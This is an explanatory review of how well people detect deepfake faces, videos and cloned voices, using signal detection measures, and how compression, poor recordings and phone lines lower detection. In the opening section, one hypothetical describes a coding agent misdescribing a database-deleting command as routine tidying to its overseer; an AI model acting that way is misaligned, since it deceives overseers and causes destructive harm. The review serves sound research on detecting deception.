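# How fatigue and poor viewing conditions reduce people's ability to detect AI-generated deception

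## How detection is measured, and how well people do in good conditions

Human detection of AI-generated deception is people's ability to tell whether a video, voice, text or proposed action from an AI system is what it appears to be. Most of the research deals with deepfakes, which are images, videos or voice recordings made or altered with AI to appear to show something real. Criminals use deepfakes for fraud and identity theft, and others use them to spread false political statements. Software catches some deepfakes, but in many settings a person still makes the final decision, and that person may be tired, in a hurry or looking at a poor copy.

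Three groups of people make these judgements. Recipients are members of the public, such as someone scrolling past a clip or answering a call from a voice that sounds like their daughter's. Professional reviewers, such as content moderators, fact-checkers and bank staff who verify identity videos, judge such material for a living. Overseers must approve, reject or check what an AI system produces or proposes to do. They can be deceived even when nothing is forged. For example, a coding agent might describe a command as routine tidying when it would delete a database, and the overseer has to notice. All three groups must decide whether to accept an item or challenge it, on inconclusive evidence.

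Nearly all the baseline experiments tested stand-ins for recipients, usually students or online volunteers. Their scores are reasonable only as a starting point for estimating how well reviewers and overseers detect deception.

### Two ways to get it wrong

If a moderator catches fewer fakes at the end of a shift than at the start, she may have become worse at telling real clips from fake ones. Or she may see the difference as well as ever but be less willing to call anything fake, because every flag means another form to fill in. Rest or a better screen might help with the first problem, and a change of rules or incentives with the second. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks like spotting aircraft on a radar screen, is the standard way to distinguish the two.

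The theory assumes that each item gives the viewer an overall impression of how fake it looks, on a scale from "obviously genuine" to "obviously fake". Real clips vary, and some look a little suspicious because of odd lighting or a stiff speaker. Fakes look more fake on average, though the best of them look fine. On a graph, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for real clips and one for fakes, and an impression in the overlap could have come from either.

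So the viewer needs a cut-off: she calls anything beyond it fake and lets the rest pass. Calling a fake item fake is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Calling a real item fake is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of fakes that she calls fake, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of real items that she calls fake. The remaining fakes are misses and the remaining real items are correct rejections, so H and F describe her performance completely.

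Two formulas turn those rates into the quantities of interest:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z(p) gives the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas can be derived by putting the centre of the real curve at 0, the centre of the fake curve at d′ and the cut-off at k, with both curves having a standard deviation of 1. The false alarm rate is the part of the real curve above k, so z(F) = −k. The hit rate is the part of the fake curve above k, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) therefore gives d′, the sensitivity, which is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means chance performance. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between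 the curves to the cut-off. A positive c means that the viewer needs a lot of evidence before she says "fake", and a negative c means that she says it readily.

In an experiment on recording quality, viewers had a hit rate of 0.733 and a false alarm rate of 0.281. These rates give a z(H) of about 0.62 and a z(F) of about −0.58, so sensitivity is 0.62 + 0.58 = 1.20 and the criterion is −½ × (0.62 − 0.58) = −0.02. The viewers separated fake from real moderately well and had almost no bias toward answering "fake" or "real".

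With equal numbers of fakes and real items, they would be right 72.6% of the time. Newspapers and many research papers report this single accuracy figure, but when it drops, it is a poor guide to what has gone wrong. The table compares those viewers with two invented reviewers whose accuracy has in both cases fallen to 65.8%.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Percent correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
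| Starting point | 0.733 | 0.281 | 72.6 | 1.20 | −0.02 |
| Sees less | 0.658 | 0.342 | 65.8 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Sees as well, more reluctant | 0.382 | 0.067 | 65.8 | 1.20 | 0.90 |

The reviewer who has become less able to tell fakes from real items misses about 34 fakes in every 100. The reviewer who is reluctant to say "fake" misses 62, although her ability to tell them apart hasn't changed. Percent correct alone would not distinguish these two cases. It also depends on the mix of items. If one item in a hundred is fake, a person who never says "fake" scores 99%.

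Papers differ in which answer they count as the signal. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment in which people judged whether a conversation partner was human, counts an AI correctly called AI as a hit. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) instead count a real face called real as a hit. Switching between the two conventions flips the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. If the fake is consistently treated as the signal, a positive c always means reluctance to say "fake".

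The other is a minor problem with short tests. Someone who catches every fake has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed each participant nine fakes and nine real videos, so they used a log-linear correction, which adds half a response to each count and one trial to each total. Nine out of nine becomes 9.5 out of 10, and the highest possible d′ in their study is 3.29.

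### What the formulas take for granted

The formulas hold only if the two curves are equally wide. Fakes could easily break that condition, since one batch may mix crude face swaps with nearly perfect ones. Suppose that impressions of fakes spread one and a half times as widely as impressions of real clips, and that their centre lies 1.2 units further along. A viewer with her cut-off at 0.6 gets a d′ of 1.0. If she becomes more reluctant to say "fake" and moves the cut-off to 1.5, the formula gives 1.3, so her sensitivity appears to have improved when only her cut-off has changed. This is a problem for research on fatigue, because the theory is supposed to separate sensitivity from the choice of cut-off.

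Researchers who doubt the assumption behind d′ can collect graded ratings instead of yes-or-no answers and compute the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a more fake-looking rating than a randomly chosen real item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used AUC in *Is this real?* after finding that their ratings were not bell-shaped and that ratings of real and fake items differed in spread. The assumption is about people's hidden impressions, not the numbers they pick on a ten-point scale, so this check does not prove that d′ would have been misleading, but AUC was still the safer choice. AUC measures only sensitivity, so any leaning toward answering "real" or "fake" has to be measured separately.

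Treating the evidence as a single line is also a simplification. A video call offers a face, a voice and a story, and a viewer might be good at judging one of these and bad at another. Ivory and colleagues had 172 adults aged 18 to 30 judge both faces and voices, and found that a person's d′ on faces accounted for about 2% of the variation in d′ on voices, a link that fell just short of statistical significance. There may be no general ability to spot fakes. If so, a person's d′ on one medium is a poor guide to their d′ on another, and when d′ drops on a video with sound, researchers cannot tell from d′ alone which kind of evidence the viewer has lost.

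A lapse is a trial on which the person does not take in the evidence and answers by default. Basic signal detection theory does not account for lapses. Suppose the viewers with rates of 0.733 and 0.281 lapse on one trial in five and let those items pass. Both rates fall by a fifth, to 0.586 and 0.225, giving a d′ of 0.97 and a c of 0.27. The viewers then appear less sensitive and more reluctant to call an item fake, even though nothing changed on the four trials in five when they were paying attention. Tired people do lapse, so a fall in d′ after a long night is not by itself evidence that fakes have become more convincing.

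### What people score when conditions are good

In the usual baseline experiment, participants see clear copies of roughly equal numbers of real and fake items. They know that some are fake, and they have no other task. Conditions outside the experiment are usually worse, so these scores are roughly an upper limit for untrained people.

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) is the largest summary, but it is already dated because its searches ended in October 2024. It pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, with a 95% interval from 48.9% to 62.1%. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, reports accuracy of 62.1% for audio, 57.3% for video, 53.2% for images and 52.0% for text. The interval for each medium includes 50%, hence the title, but "at chance" overstates the evidence. The audio interval rests on eight results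 and runs from 38% to 83%, which is too wide to show that people are guessing.

Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, looked only at still faces, in 36 studies with 13,197 participants. They found an average accuracy of 56.1% and concluded that people perform above chance. The two meta-analyses largely agree, since both put accuracy a few points above 50%, but the narrower question gave an estimate precise enough to exclude 50%. Stockner and colleagues also found that results varied widely between studies. Accuracy shifted with the type of deepfake, the way people gave their answers and the year of publication, so the average doesn't describe any particular situation. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies and found that researchers had measured performance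 in so many different ways that the results were hard to compare.

Single experiments that report both rates are more informative. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues ran two large experiments comparing people with software on the same kinds of material. In the first, 2,203 undergraduates each rated 200 faces, half of them photographs and half made by Nvidia's image generator, StyleGAN2. The researchers had removed the faces with visible flaws. In the second, 1,901 undergraduates rated 70 ten-second videos of people talking. Half were fakes, made mostly by swapping faces, from a public collection called the Deepfake Detection Challenge.

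People performed near chance on still faces, calling 31% of the fakes and 33% of the real photographs fake, with an AUC of 0.53. The better of two detection programs got 97% right. On video, people did better than the programs. They caught half the fakes and wrongly flagged a quarter of the real clips, for 63% correct and an AUC of 0.67, while the better program got 49% right. Movement seems to help people detect fakes. However, the researchers deliberately chose programs that had never trained on that video collection, and a detector tailored to it would probably have done better.

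The program scored 49% on video, and the students scored 49% on still faces. Neither could tell real from fake, but they made opposite errors. The students mostly said "real", while the program called nearly everything fake, flagging 83% of the fakes and 86% of the genuine videos. A security team would therefore get too many false alarms from the program and very few warnings from the students.

Generators have improved a great deal since both sets of fakes were made, and the newer experiments used newer material. Xue and colleagues showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, video generators current in late 2025. Ivory and colleagues used faces from Adobe Firefly and voice clones from ElevenLabs, and allowed only 2.75 seconds for each face and one hearing of each voice.

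| Material | Source | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Percent correct | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, StyleGAN2 | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.33 | 49 | AUC 0.53 |
| Videos, older face swaps | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.25 | 63 | AUC 0.67 |
| Faces, Adobe Firefly | Ivory and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.26 | 65 | d′ 0.85 |
| Voices, ElevenLabs clones | Ivory and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.44 | 54 | d′ 0.20 |
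| Videos, Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | Xue and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.37 | 62 | d′ 0.66 |

People are poor at detecting fake voices. A d′ of 0.20 means that the two curves overlap almost completely, even though participants had headphones, a quiet task and full warning. The two video rows again show the problem with percent correct. Accuracy is about 62% for both the old face swaps and the far more advanced generators of 2025, but participants in the newer study caught more fakes and raised more false alarms. The samples and clips differ too much to treat this as a trend, but it would be wrong to conclude from the similar accuracy that nothing changed.

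Some recent results are much higher. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested 200 people on face-swap videos. Participants were correct on 74% of clips taken from YouTube and 78% of home recordings of people drinking coffee or opening cupboards, while 95 automated detectors averaged 61% on the YouTube clips and 54% on the home recordings. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, report 85% accuracy for 1,664 people who judged portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Two thirds of the portraits in the pool were AI-made, so a participant who answered "AI" every time could have expected to score about 67%. Even so, 85% is far above any score students achieved on StyleGAN2 faces, which are several years older.

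So images from newer generators are not always harder to detect. StyleGAN2 was trained only to make faces, using the same photo collection that supplied the real faces in these experiments, and it is very hard to find flaws in its better images. Portraits from general-purpose image models had a look that some people had learned to recognise. In Kim and Kim's large group of phone users, those who said they relied on skin texture or a painting-like appearance scored higher. That advantage lasts only as long as generators produce that look. Kim and Kim describe their figures as a snapshot of the models available in July 2025, and every other number in the table should also be read as a snapshot of the models tested.

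### The lean towards "real"

When people misjudge whether something is genuine, they usually accept a fake as real. Psychologists call this tendency truth bias, and the usual explanation is truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014. According to the theory, people assume that what they encounter is genuine unless something makes them suspicious. This habit makes sense in everyday life, since most of what people encounter is genuine.

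In signal detection terms, truth bias is a positive criterion (c). Ivory and colleagues found a criterion of 0.24 for faces and 0.07 for voices, both reliably above zero. Students in a study by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues called 68% of the still faces and about 62% of the videos real, although only half of each were. The meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues puts the chance of detecting a deepfake at 39%, against an overall accuracy of 55.5%. Reluctance to say "fake" would produce this gap, although the two figures come from somewhat different sets of results.

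Ivory and colleagues argue that laboratory studies understate the bias toward judging items genuine, because participants have just been told that some items are synthetic, and that warning should switch the default off. People get no such warning in everyday phone use. This argument seems right, but the bias is not constant. Xue and colleagues found an average criterion of 0.02, or almost no bias, among people who judged videos in November 2025. Perhaps the public has grown warier of video. Individual criteria had a standard deviation of 0.41, so many people were still well to either side of neutral.

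People can fail to reject a fake for reasons other than truth bias, as an experiment on age shows. Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When fakes feel real*, had 61 adults aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89 rate faces in a brain scanner. Each person saw 40 photographs and 40 StyleGAN2 faces for three seconds each. On a scale from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real), the younger group gave the photographs an average of 0.18 and the fakes 0.43. The older group gave the photographs 0.17 and the fakes 1.28. Both groups therefore rated the fakes as more real than the photographs, a pattern that researchers call hyperrealism.

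Older adults rated real photographs just as younger adults did, but they rated the fakes higher. A more trusting attitude would have raised both ratings, so this looks like a difference in sensitivity. Because the fakes were rated above the real faces, d′ would be below zero, and no change of cut-off could correct that. Telling such viewers to be more suspicious would lead them to reject more real faces than fakes. Washburn and colleagues accept that truth-default theory cannot explain the pattern by itself. They suggest that generators of this type produce unusually average faces, which are easy to process and therefore feel familiar, and that older people rely more on familiarity. The brain scans partly supported this explanation. The anterior insula, a region involved in noticing untrustworthy faces, responded less to fakes than to photographs, but to a similar degree in both age groups,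 so it does not account for the difference between them.

Hyperrealism may be specific to one generation of software. Ivory and colleagues tested for it with their Firefly faces and found the opposite, with participants judging 74% of the real faces and 43% of the synthetic ones to be real. The older adults' result therefore shows how a generator can distort perception, but it does not measure how well they would detect today's fakes.

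### Confidence

Postiglione and colleagues asked participants before the task how confident they were in their ability to detect deepfakes. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.015 in one group of 100 and 0.062 in the other, so an employer could not have identified the better detectors by asking them. Neither familiarity with deepfakes nor earlier exposure to them predicted accuracy.

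Xue and colleagues found something similar using a different method. Their participants expected to get 61.9% of the videos right and got 62.5%, but expectations matched scores only on average. The lowest-scoring quarter got 45% right and had expected 59%, while the highest-scoring quarter got 82% right and had expected 64%. Nearly everyone had guessed that they would do a bit better than chance, which happened to match the average score. The contrast between the quarters is somewhat inflated because each person judged only 18 videos. Luck alone would spread the scores by about 11 percentage points, against an observed spread of 14, so many people in the bottom quarter were more unlucky than overconfident. The result of Postiglione and colleagues is firmer because each of their participants judged 60 videos, enough for real differences in skill to show, and confidence still did not track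 those differences.

Kim and Kim's study is the exception, because self-rated confidence did correlate with accuracy, at 0.41 among people on phones and 0.27 among people on computers. But Kim and Kim asked about confidence after participants had judged 20 portraits. By then participants had some sense of whether they had been seeing differences or guessing, which is not the same as a general belief that one is observant.

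People's confidence about a particular item is a more useful guide to their accuracy than their confidence in advance, at least for visual material. When Postiglione and colleagues tested people on the YouTube clips, participants' confidence averaged 0.87 when they were right and 0.74 when they were wrong, on a scale from 0.5 to 1. A platform could reasonably send low-confidence cases to a second reviewer. This would not work for voices, where confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Ivory and colleagues measured how well confidence separated each person's right answers from the wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 means no insight, and faces scored 0.59 and voices 0.48. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), an experiment with synthetic voices in phone-scam scenarios, accuracy was 37.5% and d′ was about zero, yet 47% of participants said they were "very confident" in at least five of their decisions.

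## Compressed, blurred and low-quality footage and sound

Before people see a suspicious clip, a messaging app or social network has usually compressed it, sometimes many times. The clip may also have started as a dark, shaky phone recording. Compression can hide a fake's flaws because it happens after someone has made the fake, whereas a poor original recording may make the fake itself worse. The evidence on compression is clearer because an experimenter can compress any clip without changing anything else.

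### How compression removes detail

Raw video is too large to send, so phones and platforms use lossy compression, which shrinks a file by permanently discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. In common formats such as H.264, the encoder (the program that compresses the video) typically separates brightness from colour and keeps the colour at a lower resolution. It cuts each frame into small blocks, predicts each block from its neighbours or from another frame, and keeps only the difference between the prediction and the actual picture. It then converts that difference into numbers, one for each level of detail, from broad patches of light and dark down to changes between one pixel and the next.

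Most of the loss happens in the next stage, quantisation. The encoder divides each number by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step size of 20, a value of 126 becomes 6 and is restored as 120 on playback, which nobody will notice. A value of 7 becomes 0 and stays 0. Fine detail mostly has small values, so skin texture, sensor grain and the soft edges of hair are lost first. A sharpening filter can't recover them, because the file no longer contains them.

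A setting called the constant rate factor (CRF) controls how coarse the steps are. At a CRF of 18, most viewers see no difference from the original, and 23 to 28 is acceptable for ordinary viewing. The step size in H.264 doubles about every six points, so the steps at 40 are roughly 13 times as coarse as at 18.

Re-encoding means compressing a video again each time someone uploads or forwards it. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured the settings that six platforms apply to uploads. The constant rate factor (CRF), which is higher for heavier compression, ranged from 10 on Instagram to 24 on WhatsApp, so a single upload removes fairly little detail. But platforms also resize videos and use different encoders, so each re-encoding starts from a slightly different picture and the losses add up.

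Many signs of synthesis are in the fine detail that is lost first when quality drops. Image generators leave faint, regular patterns when they enlarge a coarse internal picture to full size. Face-swapping software blends a new face into an old frame, which can leave a seam, or skin smoother than the neck below it. Liu and colleagues compared a real frame with a matching one from the video generator Wan 2.2. The generated frame had scattered traces across smooth areas such as sky and smoke. After 20 simulated re-encodes, those traces were gone, and both frames kept only the outline of the main object and the encoder's block pattern. One automatic detector that relies on such traces fell from an AUC of 0.93 to near chance within five re-encodes of the same videos.

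People can't see most of those traces, so the detector's collapse doesn't show how well viewers would do. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) lists flaws that viewers might notice, including inconsistent shading, badly aligned face boundaries, odd facial movement and lips out of time with the speech. Heavy compression can blur away a badly aligned boundary, but lip-timing errors should survive much better because they involve larger movements over many frames.

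Compression can remove some of the flaws that give fakes away, and it can add smeared skin, blocky edges and flicker to real clips, which makes them look more like fakes. In signal detection terms, the two curves move toward each other, so d′ shrinks, and viewers can't restore it by moving their cut-off.

### A controlled test

Early experiments suggested that heavy compression makes manipulated faces harder to detect, but light compression makes little difference. *FaceForensics++* (2019), which introduced a collection of manipulated face videos, asked 143 people, mostly computer science students, to classify 60 still images each. They were right on 72% of uncompressed images, 71% of lightly compressed ones (CRF 23) and 61% of heavily compressed ones (CRF 40). *FaceForensics* (2018), its predecessor, tested 14 people, who scored about 50% on heavily compressed images even though they had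 been told how much compression to expect. Both tests used still images, and both reported only the percentage correct, so it is unclear whether viewers missed more fakes or rejected more real images.

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, reported both rates. They used silent 12-second clips of single faces from a 2019 preview of the Deepfake Detection Challenge collection. They excluded the crudest fakes and any they couldn't tell from the original face, which left 300 pairs of real and fake clips.

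In the baseline condition, American adults recruited online judged 100 clips each, half of them fake. They had no time limit and learned after every answer whether they were right. Separate groups did the same task with one change:

- The researchers compressed the clips at a CRF of 40.
- Each clip lasted only two seconds.
- Viewers had to count the odd digits in a string of nine that flashed up on the video, and judged 50 clips instead of 100.
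- Only one clip in five was fake.

The paper reports 180 people per condition, but its test statistics fit groups of about 90, probably because the other half of each condition saw a version of the fakes with exaggerated flaws. About 90 people per group is still a good size for this kind of experiment.

| Condition | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ as reported | d′ from average rates | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
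| Baseline | 0.73 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 1.20 | −0.01 |
| Heavy compression | 0.66 | 0.40 | misprinted | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| Two-second clips | 0.65 | 0.28 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| Counting digits | 0.67 | 0.31 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| One fake in five | 0.55 | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.12 | 0.48 |

The table has two columns for d′ because Josephs and colleagues calculated d′ for each person and then averaged the results, which gives slightly higher values than applying the formula to the average rates. Their appendix lists a d′ of 4.57 for heavy compression, which would mean nearly perfect performance. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the next table in the appendix lists the same number as an effect size. The column calculated from average rates allows a fair comparison.

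Heavy compression cut the hit rate from 73.3% to 65.5% and raised the false alarm rate from 28% to 40%. Sensitivity fell by nearly half, while the change in criterion was small and not statistically significant. Accuracy fell from about 73% to 63%, similar to the drop in the 2019 test with stills.

Viewers caught about two thirds of the fakes whether the clips were compressed, very short or accompanied by a counting task. But compression reduced their sensitivity about twice as much as either of the other two conditions, because they wrongly called more real clips fake. Hit rates alone would therefore understate the harm from compression. Measured from the viewers' cut-off, the curve for fakes moved about 0.20 toward the curve for real clips, and the curve for real clips moved about 0.33 toward the fakes. More than half of the loss seems to have come from real footage looking more suspicious,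 assuming that viewers kept the same cut-off, which the experiment can't confirm.

Constant feedback may also have kept the criterion near zero, because a viewer who learns that she has just rejected a real clip can become more lenient with the next one. Outside the laboratory nobody corrects her, and she might start to reject every blurred clip or excuse every flaw as bad compression.

Taking the majority answer from several people did not fully solve the problem. That answer was right for 84% of clips in the baseline, 72% under heavy compression and at least 80% in the other conditions. Other people may catch a flaw that a distracted viewer misses, but they can't catch one that compression has removed from the clip.

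The scores are out of date because they describe fakes from 2019. The differences between conditions might still hold for newer fakes, depending on where their flaws are. Compression would do little to hide an object that vanishes in the middle of a scene, for example. A CRF of 40 is also much harsher than anything Liu and colleagues measured on the platforms. One ordinary upload is closer to the CRF of 23 that lowered viewers' scores by only one percentage point in 2019, so the large losses probably apply to clips that have been very heavily compressed or have gone through a long chain of reposts.

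### Two low-quality collections with opposite results

Two studies from 2026 tested people on what could fairly be called low-quality footage. People did well on CharadesDF, Postiglione and colleagues' collection of home phone recordings, but did little better than guess on reposted clips from Liu and colleagues' benchmark.

| | Home phone videos | Reposted clips |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Postiglione and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
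| Viewers | 100 | 225 |
| Clips | 60 per person, from a pool of 1,000 | the same 22 for everyone |
| Fakes | faces swapped with free software | scenes generated or edited by recent video models |
| Damage to the picture | poor light, movement and hidden faces during recording | simulated re-encoding after generation |
| Hit rate | about 0.78 | 0.445 |
| False alarm rate | about 0.21 | 0.331 |
| d′ | about 1.6 | 0.30 |
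| c | about 0 | 0.29 |

The approximate rates for the phone videos are calculated from the published accuracy (78.4%) and F1 score (0.783), which combines misses and false alarms. Automatic detectors performed close to chance on the same videos, so the recordings were harder for software than for people.

Viewers judged the reposted clips correctly 54.7% of the time. Twelve of the 22 clips were fake, so someone who called everything fake would have scored 54.5%. The viewers were 212 undergraduates, who scored 55%, and 13 AI specialists, who scored 52%.

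#### The type of fake

Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of fake people saw. In a test for *VideoForensicsHQ* (2020), 61 people judged two kinds of manipulated face video in one sitting. They called 85.7% of one kind fake but only 34.2% of the other, and wrongly flagged 15% of the real videos. Those rates give a d′ of about 2.1 for the easier fakes and 0.63 for the harder ones. This difference is nearly three times as large as the effect of heavy compression in the experiment by Josephs and colleagues.

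Clean clips from recent generators are already hard to detect. Xue and colleagues' participants had a d′ of 0.66 on them, so most of the drop from 1.6 to 0.30 could have happened before any re-encoding. If re-encoding then reduced sensitivity by the same proportion as heavy compression did in the controlled experiment, d′ would fall to about 0.37. This rough estimate combines results from different clips and different people, and the platforms' settings are gentler than that experiment's, but the type of fake seems to matter more than re-encoding.

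Results also varied among the reposted clips. Three of the 12 fakes were extended videos, in which a model continues a piece of real footage. Undergraduates flagged these fakes 29% of the time and the real clip in the same category just as often, a d′ of zero. Without the extended videos, their d′ rises from 0.31 to about 0.43. They did best, at 65% correct, on the four clips that Liu and colleagues had chosen to represent compression. This counts against re-encoding as the explanation for the low scores, but four clips are far too few to rule it out.

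#### Face size

Postiglione and colleagues call face size the most robust predictor of accuracy, but for human viewers this holds only in their YouTube clips, where accuracy rose from about 67% for the smallest faces to 87% for the largest. In the phone videos, the link with individual viewers' accuracy was weaker and no longer significant once the researchers corrected for testing 20 quality measures. Faces filled about 5% of the frame in the typical video of both collections, so face size can't explain why people did slightly better on the phone videos.

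It may still contribute to the poor scores on reposted clips. Liu's collection includes a lot of war, crime, disaster and surveillance footage, in which faces are often small or absent. Skill at noticing odd skin or a badly fitted face is of little use with such footage.

#### Poor recording and re-encoding

The phone videos were darker and blurrier than the YouTube clips. Their median sharpness was 40, compared with 74 for the YouTube clips, and software could find a face in only 81% of their frames on average, compared with nearly all frames on YouTube. Even so, people did slightly better on the phone videos. Together, the 20 quality measures explained about 6% of the variation in how well people did across the phone videos.

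A likely reason is that the face-swapping software had to work from the same bad footage. When someone turns away or lifts a mug in front of their mouth, the software has to fit a new face to a head that is barely visible, and it makes mistakes that end up in the video. Re-encoding happens after the swap and hides such mistakes. This is an inference, since Postiglione and colleagues did not make the same fakes from good and bad recordings. Caution is also needed because their analysis of picture quality left out 221 phone videos in which the software found no usable face, presumably some of the worst. They also describe an earlier demonstration with a judge chopping wood, in which the moving camera and a small, partly hidden face seem to have made the fakes hard to detect for both people and software.

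The reposted clips had also been edited. Liu's team sped up or slowed down 40% of the videos in the benchmark and cropped 30% to remove clues that people might use, such as unnatural playback speed and distorted objects near the edge of the frame. Ordinary platforms don't do this on purpose, so the survey probably understates how well people would do with the same clips on a normal feed.

#### The small set of clips

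With 225 viewers, the survey gives a precise estimate of accuracy on these 22 clips but a much less precise one for reposted video in general. In the two collections that Postiglione and colleagues tested, human accuracy on individual videos had a standard deviation of 19 to 23 percentage points. If accuracy on the reposted clips varied by a similar amount, an average over 22 of them would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. Chance would not then explain a gap of more than 20 points, unless the team happened to pick unusually hard clips.

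No one has yet shown one group of people recent AI videos in their original form and another group the same videos after five or ten reposts. Liu's team made this comparison with detectors but not with people. The survey shows that people struggle with recent reposted fakes, but without this experiment it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the reposting.

### Real footage that looks altered

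Damage to picture or sound can also make viewers suspicious of a genuine video. Wegmann and colleagues showed American adults one of several versions of a real educational video about viruses and asked whether they thought it had been digitally altered. In one experiment with 355 people, 10% thought the untouched video had been altered. The figure was 23% with a mild echo on the voice, 41% with the sound one second late, and 63% with ghosting, a faint, drifting copy of the picture laid over the original.

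In a later experiment, the researchers replaced the presenter's face and voice with synthetic ones, and 54% of viewers said the video was altered. Ghosting a real video aroused more suspicion, shifting judgments about 1.6 units toward "altered" on a standard normal scale, compared with about 1.2 for the synthetic face and voice.

If the same damage makes fakes look more suspicious by as much as it does real footage, both curves move by the same amount and d′ doesn't change. The viewer's cut-off also stays where it was, but hits and false alarms both increase, so the calculated criterion is lower. A moderator could therefore appear from her statistics to have become more suspicious when she was applying the same standard to worse footage. Wegmann's team did not add ghosting to any fakes, so we can't tell from their results how much of the effect would come from this shift. In the experiment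 by Josephs and colleagues, false alarms rose but hits fell, which a change in criterion alone can't produce.

The ghosting result is also limited as evidence about fakes, because viewers who say a ghosted video has been digitally altered are right, even though the presenter is real. Viewers still found the message credible, rating it 5.8 out of 7 with strong ghosting and 6.2 without. Ghosting is also strange and rarely seen, whereas most people have watched thousands of compressed videos and may have learned to ignore the blur. In Liu's survey, undergraduates flagged about 36% of real clips with common camera faults, such as a lens hunting for focus, and 34% of real clips overall. This is weak evidence because there were only three such clips, but it doesn't suggest that familiar faults make people more likely to call real videos fake.

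### Cloned voices on a bad line

Cloned voices should be harder to detect over the phone. A traditional phone line carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, which cuts off most of the hiss in "s" and "f" and much of the sound of breathing. Mobile phones also use speech codecs, programs that compress a voice by describing the speaker's vocal tract and the sound that drives it. The receiving phone rebuilds the voice from that description. A real voice on a mobile call is therefore already partly synthetic, which probably makes real and cloned voices sound more alike.

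Tests with software fit this expectation. The detector in *SONAR* (2025) had an error rate of about 6% on audio with 16,000 samples per second, which rose to about 50%, no better than guessing, when the rate was reduced to 4,000. This lowest setting removes everything above 2,000 hertz, which is more than a phone line removes. Training the detector on narrow-band audio restored most of its accuracy, so some evidence of synthesis survives in the lower frequencies.

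*Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) suggests that one acoustic cue may survive compression. A detector that measured only the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, had almost the same error rate under seven transmission conditions, while one that used a full set of features became unstable on narrow-band phone audio. The first formant lies mostly within the frequency range that a phone line carries. *RVCBench* (2026), a test of voice-cloning models, found that compression distorted the clones from every model and made them less intelligible, to varying degrees. It compared clones with their own uncompressed versions, so it doesn't show whether real and cloned voices became harder to tell apart.

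Few studies have directly tested human listeners on low-quality sound. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, most of which found accuracy between 60% and 80%, and cites only two studies on background noise. None of the listening experiments described here played people the same real and cloned voices both in full quality and over a phone line, so they don't show how much a phone call changes d′.

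Erscoi and Kinnunen's *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of noise, but it had no quiet condition for comparison. The researchers mixed everyday background sound into 20 recordings and asked 47 people to mark the parts that sounded artificial. Listeners scored below chance on fully synthetic speech. The noise is unlikely to be the main reason, because the speech was about 300 times as powerful as the background. The scoring was also severe. It measured the share of fifth-of-a-second windows that a listener judged correctly, so someone who marked only one suspicious word in a fully synthetic clip would get a very low score. The same listeners rated synthetic and real voices differently on qualities such as how mechanical they sounded, so they had picked up some of the difference.

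Listeners may also treat poor sound as a clue. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, cite work by Warren and colleagues in which preconceptions about noise and accents misled people. In their own study, 1,768 people played an online game in which they judged voices on whatever equipment they had. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 35.9% of the real recordings. In a similar game in 2021, the figures were 72.9% and 27.3%.

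Listeners in the newer game were somewhat more suspicious and also less able to tell real speech from synthetic. By the standard formulas, d′ dropped from 1.21 to 0.92 and c from about 0 to −0.10. The rates don't quite support Müller and Choong's conclusion that people only distrust real speech more and have not become worse at hearing synthesis. Distrust alone would have raised the hit rate along with the false alarm rate, but the hit rate fell slightly. Better clones are an obvious cause of the decline in detection. Sound quality may be another, because the newer game drew some of its real voices from recordings collected online, and rough but genuine audio could easily sound fake. The study did not test the effect of sound quality.

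A bad phone line can't make the best voice clones much harder to detect. Listeners in the study by Ivory and colleagues were already close to guessing, at 54% correct, and losing half of their sensitivity would lower that only to about 52%. A phone line matters more for lower-quality clones, because it can hide a buzz or metallic edge that a listener might have caught in a clean recording.

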